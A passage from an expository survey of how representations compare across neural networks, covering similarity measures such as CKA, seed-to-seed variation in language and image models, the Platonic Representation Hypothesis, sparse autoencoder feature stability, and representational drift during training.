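The main question here is whether the distances predict o.o.d. accuracy. Ding and colleagues used BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and small image classifiers called ResNets. They always measured the representations on ordinary, in-distribution inputs. The rank correlations were:

| What differed between the networks | o.o.d. test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
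|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet: training seed | corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The word-overlap test contains pairs like "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", where the second sentence reuses the first one's words but doesn't follow from it. Accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% across 100 models with the same pretraining. These models' representations of ordinary sentences partly predicted how the models would differ on unusual ones.

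When the pretraining seed also varied, most of that correlation with accuracy disappeared. Ding and colleagues suggest that there may have been less variation in accuracy to predict, or that it may be harder to account for both sources of randomness at once. They didn't expect correlations near 1 anyway, because representations can differ in many ways that don't affect a particular test.

In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) reran the test with both BERT seeds varying, using a measure that combines several layers. They turn each layer's similarity matrix into a matrix of transition probabilities for a random walk between inputs, multiply these matrices together, and compare the products by CKA. This raised the rank correlation to 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers, which is still too low to replace an o.o.d. test. On another benchmark, the best choice of layers depended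 on which behaviour was being predicted.

The other benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), ran 24 measures through six tests, and no measure did best in all of them. For BERT models fine-tuned on film reviews with different seeds, CKA did not predict differences in i.i.d. accuracy (−0.06) but was better at predicting differences in the models' individual output probabilities (0.48).

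One of the ReSi tests concerns shortcuts. Klabunde and colleagues planted a cue in the training data that indicated the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance. They checked whether networks trained with equally reliable cues had more similar representations than networks trained with cues of different reliability. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of these groups, CKA and Procrustes distance both scored 1.00 for a ResNet, but only 0.38 and 0.43 for BERT, where the best measures reached 0.64. So similarity scores can sometimes reveal that networks rely on different cues. However, the researchers made this easier by randomising the cue in the inputs they used for the comparison, which requires knowing what the cue is.

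A high average similarity can also mislead about individual inputs. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compared networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo dataset. Overall similarity scores were higher for images on which two networks disagreed than for images on which they agreed.

### When is a claim of convergence true?

Some researchers claim that different networks converge on the same representation, most famously in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that we can't assess such a claim until we specify which transformations leave a representation "the same". For instance, the stretched copy of our four points is the same representation as the original if we allow all invertible linear maps, but not if we allow only rotations and uniform scaling.

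The permitted transformations form a mathematical group, which means we can combine any two and undo any one. The group's action is how each transformation changes a representation. Yao and colleagues ask anyone who makes a claim about representations to specify the group, the kind of object the claim is about (such as a direction or subspace), the procedure that extracts the object, and the property it is supposed to have. Transforming the representation should transform the extracted object correspondingly, without changing whether the object has the property.

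Whether two representations count as converged depends on which transformations the comparison allows. If it allows all invertible linear maps and the layers are wider than the number of inputs, then by Kornblith and colleagues' theorem convergence is close to trivially true. If it allows only rotations and shifts, the distances between the inputs' representations must match, which is unlikely for models with different widths and training objectives. Most published tests use CKA or nearest neighbours, so they implicitly allow uniform scaling as well. Two representations can also match on one set of inputs and differ on another.

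The architecture constrains the choice of group. If it allows a transformation that leaves the network's function unchanged, any claim about that function must still hold after the transformation. As the previous section explained, we can transform a transformer's query vectors by any invertible matrix if we also transform the keys to compensate. The angle between two key vectors therefore depends on the particular weights, and can change while the function the network computes stays the same.

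One objection is that the angles in a particular set of weights are facts about the network we actually use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who draws a more general conclusion must show that the angles are stable across seeds and training runs. This seems right, and a frozen probe, for example, does depend on one set of weights. Naming the group doesn't settle every dispute about convergence, because real comparisons give scores like 0.7 and someone also has to say how high a score counts as convergence.

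### Which measure answers which question?

A frozen probe depends on the particular coordinates of the representation it was trained on. CKA, CCA, Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap don't change when a representation is rotated, so they can't be used to tell whether the probe will still work. In the previous section's toy network, a rotation reduced a probe's accuracy to chance, yet the original and rotated representations would match perfectly on all four measures.

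These measures are more informative about retrained probes. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) imagine giving every input a random target value, fitting the best linear readout of those targets from each network, and comparing the two readouts' outputs. The average agreement over many such targets equals CKA if the fit penalises large weights, and a version of CCA if it penalises large outputs. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts are similar on average, but the converse holds only when the activity has few effective dimensions.

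| Practical question | What to compute |
|---|---|
| Will a frozen probe still work? | Its accuracy on labelled examples from the new representation |
| Will a retrained linear probe work? | The accuracy of a probe retrained and tested on the new representation |
| Can we convert an old probe without new labels? | A regression that predicts the old activations from the new ones on the same inputs |
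| Do two networks treat the same inputs as alike? | CKA, RSA or shared neighbours |
| Can one network's later layers use another's representation? | Stitching, in both directions |
| Have a network's main directions of activity moved? | Principal subspace angles between checkpoints |
| Will two networks behave alike on shifted inputs? | Their outputs on shifted inputs |

A linear probe with weights $w$ on the old activations $X$ can be converted to one on the new activations $Y$ if $X\approx YB$ for some matrix $B$. The converted probe has weights $Bw$, because $Xw\approx YBw$.

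If only one concept matters, such as whether a request is harmful, testing a probe for that concept is safer than relying on an overall score. Measures like CKA don't identify which features two networks share, as Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*.

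## How alike are networks trained separately on the same data?

Networks trained the same way but with different random seeds usually reach nearly the same test score. They also tend to encode mostly the same information and arrange broad categories similarly. They differ far more in which neurons or directions encode which information, in how they arrange individual examples within a category, and even in their answers to individual questions.

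### Image networks

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. All ten saw the same images in the same order, so they differed only in their initial weights. Their accuracies were between 84.4% and 85.9%. The researchers compared the copies layer by layer with RSA, measuring the distances between each network's representations of 1,000 test images. They scored each pair of networks by the squared correlation between their two sets of distances, which is the share of variance the sets have in common.

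In the first layer the copies were nearly identical. The shared variance then fell with depth, to 44% in the last layer. In a seven-layer network it fell to 71%. In AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, it fell to a low of 62%, then rose to 84% in the penultimate layer. Networks that learned the same categories from entirely different images differed about as much as networks that differed only in their initial weights.

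Part of the drop comes from the choice of measure. The 44% is for correlation distance, which can change when a representation rotates. With Euclidean distance, which rotation doesn't change, the last layers shared 74%. But Euclidean distance also reflects how strongly an image activates the layer overall, and Mehrer and colleagues suspect that this hides finer differences. So it's hard to say exactly how alike the last layers are, though similarity fell with depth under every distance they tried.

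Their explanation is that training rewards a classifier for separating cats from trucks, but not for placing any particular cat next to any other. To test this, they averaged the activations for each category and compared the ten averages across networks. In the last layer, these averages shared 88% of their variance across networks, compared with 44% for individual images. Averages over random groups of images usually agreed less, so averaging alone doesn't explain the difference. But distances between images of the same category became less consistent with depth at about the same rate as the full set of distances.

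Constraining the network more made the copies more alike. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, raised the shared variance in the last layer from 44% to 65% at a rate of 60%. Higher rates made the copies less alike again, because the category averages began to differ between copies.

In the previous section's test, CKA nearly always matched a layer to the corresponding layer of another network. But a layer can resemble its counterpart more than any other layer and still arrange many images differently. Neuroscientists often compare a brain with a single trained network. Mehrer and colleagues, writing mainly for them, recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and drawing conclusions from a group.

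### Language models: the same information in different places

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Even the largest is tiny by current standards. The seed changed both the initial weights and how the training text was split and ordered, so one can't tell which of these caused a given difference between runs.

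Van der Wal and colleagues trained linear probes on each model for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, names and sentiment. Among models of the same size, the probes reached similar scores regardless of seed, and the scores rose at about the same points in training. The researchers conclude that representations "remain similar across seeds".

Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that every network encodes the information in a form that some linear probe can read. They trained a new probe for each network, so the scores could be equal even if the information lay in a different direction in each. They used subspace angles to compare directions only between consecutive checkpoints of the same run, so they didn't test whether separately trained networks use similar directions. Those angles shrank to about 20 degrees by the end of training, which is evidence that a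 network's representation changes more slowly late in training.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) also leaves open whether layers match between runs. It computed CKA between layers of the same model and found nearly the same pattern for three seeds, with a correlation above 0.99. But layers 5 and 6 could be equally similar to each other in every run without layer 5 of one run matching layer 5 of another.

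Individual neurons mostly don't match. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They then subtracted the best correlation achieved by a set of random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if more than 0.5 remained on average. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized model passed, and about 4% in the small one. They acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary, but the neurons that passed usually had a clear meaning. For example, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that the share of universal neurons rose only from under 5%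 to nearly 6% between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps.

Even if the neurons don't match between runs, the directions might still match after a rotation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine runs of the 70-million-weight model. McCann fitted a tool that compresses and reconstructs activations to one run, then applied it to another. The reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation every time. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two runs. After this single rotation, the tool worked almost as well on the second run as a tool fitted to that run.

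The rotations McCann found were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Rotating the residual stream can leave a transformer's output unchanged, as an earlier section explained, so little may push two runs toward the same orientation. McCann tested nothing near the size of a frontier model. If the result holds for larger models, a frozen probe from one run would be useless on another, but one could rotate it to fit the other run without new labels.

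### Language models: different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues also checked how far models with different seeds gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, $p_e$ is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

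Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, were clear outliers. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy was unusually low. Van der Wal and colleagues also tracked simple statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, which began to deviate long before the accuracy fell. However, a reliable forecast of the final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so it would have saved little computation. Someone who had trained only one of these runs could not have known that it was unusual.

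Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at the full probabilities that five of the ten runs assign to the next token. They measured the difference between two models with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p')=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

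The sum runs over all possible next tokens $s$. Averaged over several thousand contexts, the difference between seeds went through four phases:

| Training steps | Difference between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | hardly changes | every token about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | falls sharply | common tokens likely, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | rises sharply | context begins to matter, in a different way in each run |
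| 2,000 onwards | falls slowly in larger models | predictions settle |

Every model's loss fell throughout, so each was getting better at predicting the text even as the models became less alike between steps 256 and 2,000. This is possible because models can predict text partly correctly in many different ways.

In the last phase, larger models converged faster. The smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had been at the start. The kind of word also mattered. Models came to agree on frequent words and on function words like "the" and "of", but for rare words they ended up further apart than before training. (An untrained model gives every word about the same probability, so untrained models agree quite well.)

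These results concern outputs, so they don't show whether the hidden layers converge too. They suggest that the disagreement seen in small models may shrink as models get larger. A later section covers how differently networks trained from different seeds behave on out-of-distribution tests.

### Do all good networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) goes much further, arguing that networks with different architectures, objectives and even types of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The argument is that images and captions both come from the same world, so a network that models either well enough should end up representing that world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

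"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models by counting shared nearest neighbours, and found that models that did well on more tasks were more alike. It then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and checked whether each image had the same neighbours as its caption. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models.

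Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons why networks might learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks should narrow the options. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best solution, whereas two small ones may each learn a different approximation of it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. For example, touch doesn't convey colour, so a network trained only on touch couldn't fully match one trained on photographs.

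By contrast, Mehrer and colleagues found that their ten networks were most alike after the first pass through the training data and became less alike as their accuracy rose. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because Huh and colleagues compared fully trained models of different ability, while Mehrer and colleagues followed the same small classifiers during training. A ten-category task also constrains a network's representations much less than predicting all kinds of text does.

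Similarity scores can also rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated, which is a more serious problem. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

One is width. Suppose we record $n$ inputs in two layers with $d$ neurons each, and all the activations are independent random numbers with variance 1. The two layers have nothing to do with each other. But each neuron in one will correlate slightly with each neuron in the other by chance, and there are $d^2$ such pairs. Working through the CKA formula from the previous section gives an expected score of roughly

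$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons, the score is about 0.5, and with 8,192 neurons it is about 0.89. Activations in real networks vary mostly along a few directions, which reduces the effect, but wider layers still get higher scores without being more alike. For unrelated layers of any width, the expected share of common neighbours is only $k/(n-1)$, which is about 0.01 for $k=10$ and 1,024 inputs.

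The other reason is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times gives the range of scores that unrelated representations would get. They take the score $\tau$ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, and rescale the real score $s$ so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect match stays 1:

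$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Better models seem to agree more on which inputs are close to each other, but most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry came from models getting wider and deeper.

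Gröger and colleagues also found no agreement between networks in the actual distances between neighbours. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which inputs are near each other. They found no evidence of global convergence but don't claim to have ruled it out.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes up two distinctions. Counting shared neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, so their results might differ for reasons unrelated to local versus global structure. To separate the two distinctions, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure uses each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total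 length. With 1,024 inputs, each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

On the same 204 pairs, and with the same correction, the trees of better models overlapped more, much as their neighbours did. You and colleagues then made both measures stricter by counting a shared link less if its length differed between the models. The link's weight is $\exp(-|\log(D_X/D_Y)|/\tau)$, where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are its lengths in the two models after normalisation, and $\tau$ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets how much difference to tolerate. The table shows how much of each score was left:

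| $\tau$ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Shared neighbours: score left | Shared tree links: score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, since the lower settings require almost identical lengths. More tellingly, the advantage of more capable models also shrank as the requirement became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

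The evidence for local agreement is well supported, but global agreement is less certain because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Some of the overlap between trees is therefore local agreement counted again, which may partly explain why the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across model pairs. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

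The result also depends on the inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because a representation is the product of both a network and the data it receives. In a small experiment reported in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026), Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues rotated the final layers of five different language models into a common space. Given one model's activation for a short text, they could find the same text among another model's activations over 90% of the time, compared with 3% by guessing. For mathematical expressions, which they hadn't used to fit the rotations, this worked only 30% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Rotations also worked far less well in the middle layers.

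Even perfect alignment between models wouldn't establish that they have found the structure of reality, since models that learn from similar data could also share its errors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes the modest claim that models converge on similar statistics from the metaphysical claim that they converge on the structure of reality, and argues that the evidence so far doesn't support the metaphysical claim.

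### When only the reading tool is retrained

Seeds affect both the networks and the tools researchers use to interpret a fixed network, and it's easy to confuse the two effects.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to break activations down into recognisable parts. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from that list:

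$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is called a latent or feature and has its own direction in activation space, given by a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The full set of directions is the dictionary. In the common TopK version, $\sigma$ keeps only the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and try to describe what it responds to. Many hoped this would reveal the features a network really uses.

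Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoders' initial weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too. For a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, 42% of features were shared between dictionaries of about 32,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 features. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

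Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite accurately when it would activate. A researcher who trains only one autoencoder will therefore miss some meaningful features that another seed would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

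Smaller dictionaries are more reproducible. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched across seeds in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The largest dictionary also allowed more features to be active at once, which by itself lowers the overlap, according to Paulo and Belrose. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average of about 93% for a dictionary of 15.

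McCann's reconstruction tool was also a sparse autoencoder. McCann reported that 98% of the decoding directions matched between autoencoders trained on different networks, before any rotation. The cut-off was looser, a cosine of 0.5, but this is still far more than Paulo and Belrose found on a single network. The figure also fits poorly with McCann's own conclusion, because directions in two randomly rotated spaces shouldn't line up. The finding that one rotation restores the reconstruction doesn't depend on this figure, but the discrepancy is a reason to repeat the experiment.

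In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders had a feature with a similar decoding direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other autoencoders. That is more than Paulo and Belrose's figures would suggest, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and didn't require the encoding directions to match.

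Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly compensates for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things like word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but together they spanned much the same space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions among one autoencoder's unstable features, and these directions accounted well for the other autoencoders' unstable features. To show how this can happen, they built an artificial example with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in many different directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every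 seed. They also found the plane but divided it into different features each time, and a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

The same may happen in language models, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature. The shared space in GPT-2 is also much less compact than a plane. The unstable features effectively filled about 60% of the available dimensions, and two subspaces that large overlap a lot by chance.

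More training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises large activations instead of keeping the top $k$, had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the network's activations less accurately (83% of the variance, against 89% at similar sparsity).

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatic methods still produced plausible descriptions of many of the features, but few of the features reappeared with another seed. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real, and training a second autoencoder is a useful check. Gerasimov and colleagues then combined runs by building a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often and training it briefly. It was more stable than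 an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed the activations about as well.

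## Do representations settle as training goes on?

Van der Wal and colleagues found that a language model's representations change more slowly late in training, but this doesn't show that they stop changing. Braun and colleagues directly moved a network's weights along the solution manifold, the set of equally good solutions, rather than leaving this to training. Whether ordinary training also moves weights along the manifold depends on what still changes them once the loss is flat.

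### Noise from individual examples

When the average loss over examples can't fall any further, individual examples still have gradients, which cancel only on average. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out the consequences for a linear network trained to reproduce its input, one example at a time. Weight decay of strength $\gamma$ shrinks the weights at every step, while each example pushes them back up along the directions it contains. These two effects balance only when averaged over many examples.

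Drift then arises in three steps:

1. An example knocks the weights slightly off the solution manifold. The average gradient pulls them back, so the deviations stay small, with a variance proportional to the learning rate $\eta$.
2. While the weights are off the manifold, the next example's gradient also has a small component along it, in proportion to the deviation. (Exactly on the manifold, this component is zero.)
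3. Every point on the manifold has the same loss, so nothing reverses a move along it, and the moves add up to a random walk.

A typical move along the manifold has size $\eta\times\sqrt{\eta}$. The speed of a random walk depends on the square of its steps, so the drift rate grows as $\eta^3$, and halving the learning rate cuts the drift per training step to an eighth. For $n$ independent inputs with variance 1, the hidden representation of any one stimulus rotates at the rate

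$$D=\frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{16(1-\gamma)}(n-1)(n+2)$$

Without weight decay, this network would fit every example exactly, and there would be no noise and no drift. Weight decay also keeps the representation from stretching, so it can only rotate. Distances between stimuli fluctuate a little but keep the same average, while a frozen probe gradually stops working.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov then made one stimulus more common, showing it with probability $\alpha$ and random inputs otherwise. Its representation drifted more slowly than those of the other stimuli. In a large network, the formula gives a difference of about $5\alpha/4$ when $\alpha$ is small, and at $\alpha=0.5$ the common stimulus's representation drifts at about 46% of the others' speed. This agrees with recordings from the mouse piriform cortex, where responses to familiar smells drift more slowly.

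### Noise from things the network ignores

Pashakhanloo later showed that inputs a network has learned to ignore can still make its representations of other inputs drift. When a relevant and an irrelevant component appear in the same example, the learning rule slightly strengthens the link between them, as if they generally occurred together. Later examples undo this.

The effect is easiest to see in Oja's rule, a simple learning rule that finds the directions along which the data vary most. Once the network has found them, a further example $x$ changes the weights by

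$$\Delta W=\eta\,W x_{\text{rel}}\,x_{\text{irr}}^\top$$

where $x_{\text{rel}}$ is the part of $x$ that the network keeps and $x_{\text{irr}}$ the part it discards. If either part is missing, the weights don't change. If both are present, the weights leave the solution manifold, and the random walk follows as before. With $m$ outputs, $n$ inputs, variance 1 in the relevant directions and a small variance $\lambda$ in the irrelevant ones, the drift rate is about $\tfrac{1}{8}\eta^3\lambda^2(m-1)(n-m)$. It again grows as the cube of the learning rate, and doubling $\lambda$ quadruples it.

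A supervised two-layer network with weight decay drifts even without irrelevant inputs, but irrelevant inputs make it drift faster. If $k$ of the $n$ input directions matter, the drift rate is proportional to $k+2+(n-k)\lambda/2$. With 10 relevant directions out of 1,000 and $\lambda=0.1$, the network drifts about five times as fast as it would with no input along the other 990.

Pashakhanloo tested the theory on handwritten digits, each compressed to 20 numbers. As the hidden layer of an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) grew from a few neurons to 20, drift first sped up and then fell to zero. A wider layer's representation can rotate in more ways, but the layer also discards less of the input, and at 20 neurons it discards nothing. Adding random noise directly to the weights instead makes drift increase with the width of the layer. In principle, experimenters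 could use this difference to find out which kind of noise causes drift in a brain.

The derivations cover only linear networks. In one non-linear simulation, a network was trained to report a position on a ring while ignoring six noisy inputs. Its neurons learned to respond to particular parts of the ring. With further training, the parts they responded to shifted, but the similarities between the network's representations of different positions stayed the same. Noisier inputs made the shifts faster.

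### Slow movement towards flat regions

In the two accounts so far, drift has no preferred direction. But Ratzon and colleagues argue that, among solutions with the same loss, noise pushes a network towards the flatter ones, around which the loss rises more slowly. Their example is the two-parameter loss $L(x,y)=(xy)^2$, which is zero everywhere on the horizontal axis but has steeper valley walls where $|x|$ is larger.

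Suppose the parameters are at $(2,0)$ and noise moves them to $(2,0.1)$ or $(2,-0.1)$. The gradient $(2xy^2,\,2x^2y)$ is then $(0.04,\,0.8)$ or $(0.04,\,-0.8)$, respectively. The large component returns the parameters to the axis and averages out over time. The small component is positive in both cases, so each correction also reduces $x$ a little, and the parameters gradually move to where the valley is flatter.

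This would explain why the share of active neurons in their simulations kept falling long after performance had levelled off. Silent neurons make the simulated network's loss flatter, since a ReLU neuron far below its threshold stays at zero when its weights change slightly. They trained this network, which had one hidden layer, to predict what an animal running along a corridor would see next. The neurons that stayed active became more informative about position. Recordings from the mouse and rat hippocampus in four laboratories showed the same combination of fewer active cells and more information per cell.

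The pattern held in nearly all of several hundred simulations with different tasks and learning rules. Stronger noise made the network reach its final level of sparsity sooner, in some cases by orders of magnitude, but didn't change that level. With plain gradient descent and no noise, nothing changed after the loss converged. Adam, the kind of optimiser used for most language models, made the network sparser even without added noise. Putting the noise into the training targets instead silenced fewer neurons, so sparsity isn't a universal sign of this process.

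| Source of movement | Effect of learning rate | Inputs seen often | Course over time at a constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual examples, with weight decay | drift per step grows as $\eta^3$ | drift more slowly | steady random walk |
| Irrelevant inputs | drift per step grows as $\eta^3$ | no specific prediction | steady random walk |
| Pull towards flat regions | no formula, but more noise speeds it up | no specific prediction | directed at first, then a random walk |

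### A code model over two trillion tokens

Wilam looked for drift in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model trained mainly on code, using 35 checkpoints between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion tokens of training. The learning rate was constant throughout this period.

The study follows 169 constructs of the programming language Python, such as the `for` loop and the function `len`. To find out which neurons respond to a `for` loop, Wilam generated 720 short programs that contain one and 720 in which the word "for" mostly appears in a comment, a string or a name. For each of the model's 147,456 neurons, Wilam subtracted the average activation on the second set from the average on the first, then divided the difference by that neuron's normal variation. The 7,373 neurons (5%) with the largest results are the construct's "carriers".

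Some neurons will enter or leave the top 5% just because the programs contain different variable names, so Wilam generated every set of programs twice. At a trained checkpoint, the two versions typically agreed on 84% of the carriers, compared with 5% expected by chance. A 16% change between checkpoints is therefore no more than noise would produce.

For 16 constructs, the grammar determines or narrows down the next token at certain positions. For example, a colon must follow `for x in y`. The loss at most of these positions reached its lowest level within the first 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training. It then stayed flat in 20 of 24 series of measurements and rose slightly in the other four. Where only one token was possible, the loss was about 0.09 nats, meaning the model gave the right token a probability of roughly 91%. The loss on the training text as a whole kept falling, so the model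 was still learning at other positions after it had stopped improving at these.

Meanwhile, the model came to depend more on whichever neurons were the carriers at the time. Wilam switched them off and measured how much more the loss rose than when a random set of the same size was switched off:

| Tokens seen | Extra loss from removing current carriers (median) | Constructs where it exceeded the random average | Accuracy of refitted probes (median) |
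|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 nats | 12 of 16 | 0.998 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 nats | 14 of 16 | 0.999 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 nats | 14 of 16 | 0.999 |

An extra 0.40 nats divides the probability of the right token by about 1.5. The effect ranged from almost nothing to 5.95 nats for `try`. At the end, only 8 of the 16 constructs had carriers that mattered more than any of the 320 random sets.

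The carriers themselves never settled. After subtracting the noise, the share of carriers that changed over gaps of 20,000 to 30,000 training steps fell from 0.40 at 84 billion tokens to 0.30 near the end, still about twice the noise. By the last checkpoint, only 14% of the carriers from 84 billion tokens were still carriers, and removing the earlier set no longer did clearly more damage than removing random neurons.

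Wilam had predicted that most of the 169 constructs would settle, but none did. To check that the analysis could have detected settling, Wilam added artificial examples of it to the data. The analysis detected more than 99% of the abrupt examples at any point from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, and more than 99% of the gradual examples up to about 500 billion. It missed all the gradual examples at 1 trillion tokens or later, so some constructs may have been slowly settling near the end of training.

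This test used a rule that Wilam had corrected after seeing the data. Under the original rule, twelve constructs seemed to settle at 1.527 trillion tokens. But fewer neurons change between checkpoints that are closer together, and only closely spaced checkpoints were left to compare near the end of training. Anyone who compares consecutive checkpoints can mistake closer spacing for settling.

Neurons left a construct's set of carriers 18 million times, and in 57% of those cases they rejoined it at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% for matched neurons that were outside the set at the same time. The set as a whole, however, never returned to an earlier state. Wilam interprets this to mean that each construct has a lasting pool of suitable neurons, and that its carriers at any moment are a changing sample from that pool.

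Wilam explains in *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a companion paper, that this probing method needs a new probe for each checkpoint. As with van der Wal and colleagues' probes, the high accuracies therefore show only that the information stayed readable. They don't show that the representation was stable enough for a probe trained at 84 billion tokens to still work at 2 trillion. The accuracies are also too close to perfect to reveal much change, but the typical distance of an example from the probe's decision boundary rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8.

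### Which explanation fits?

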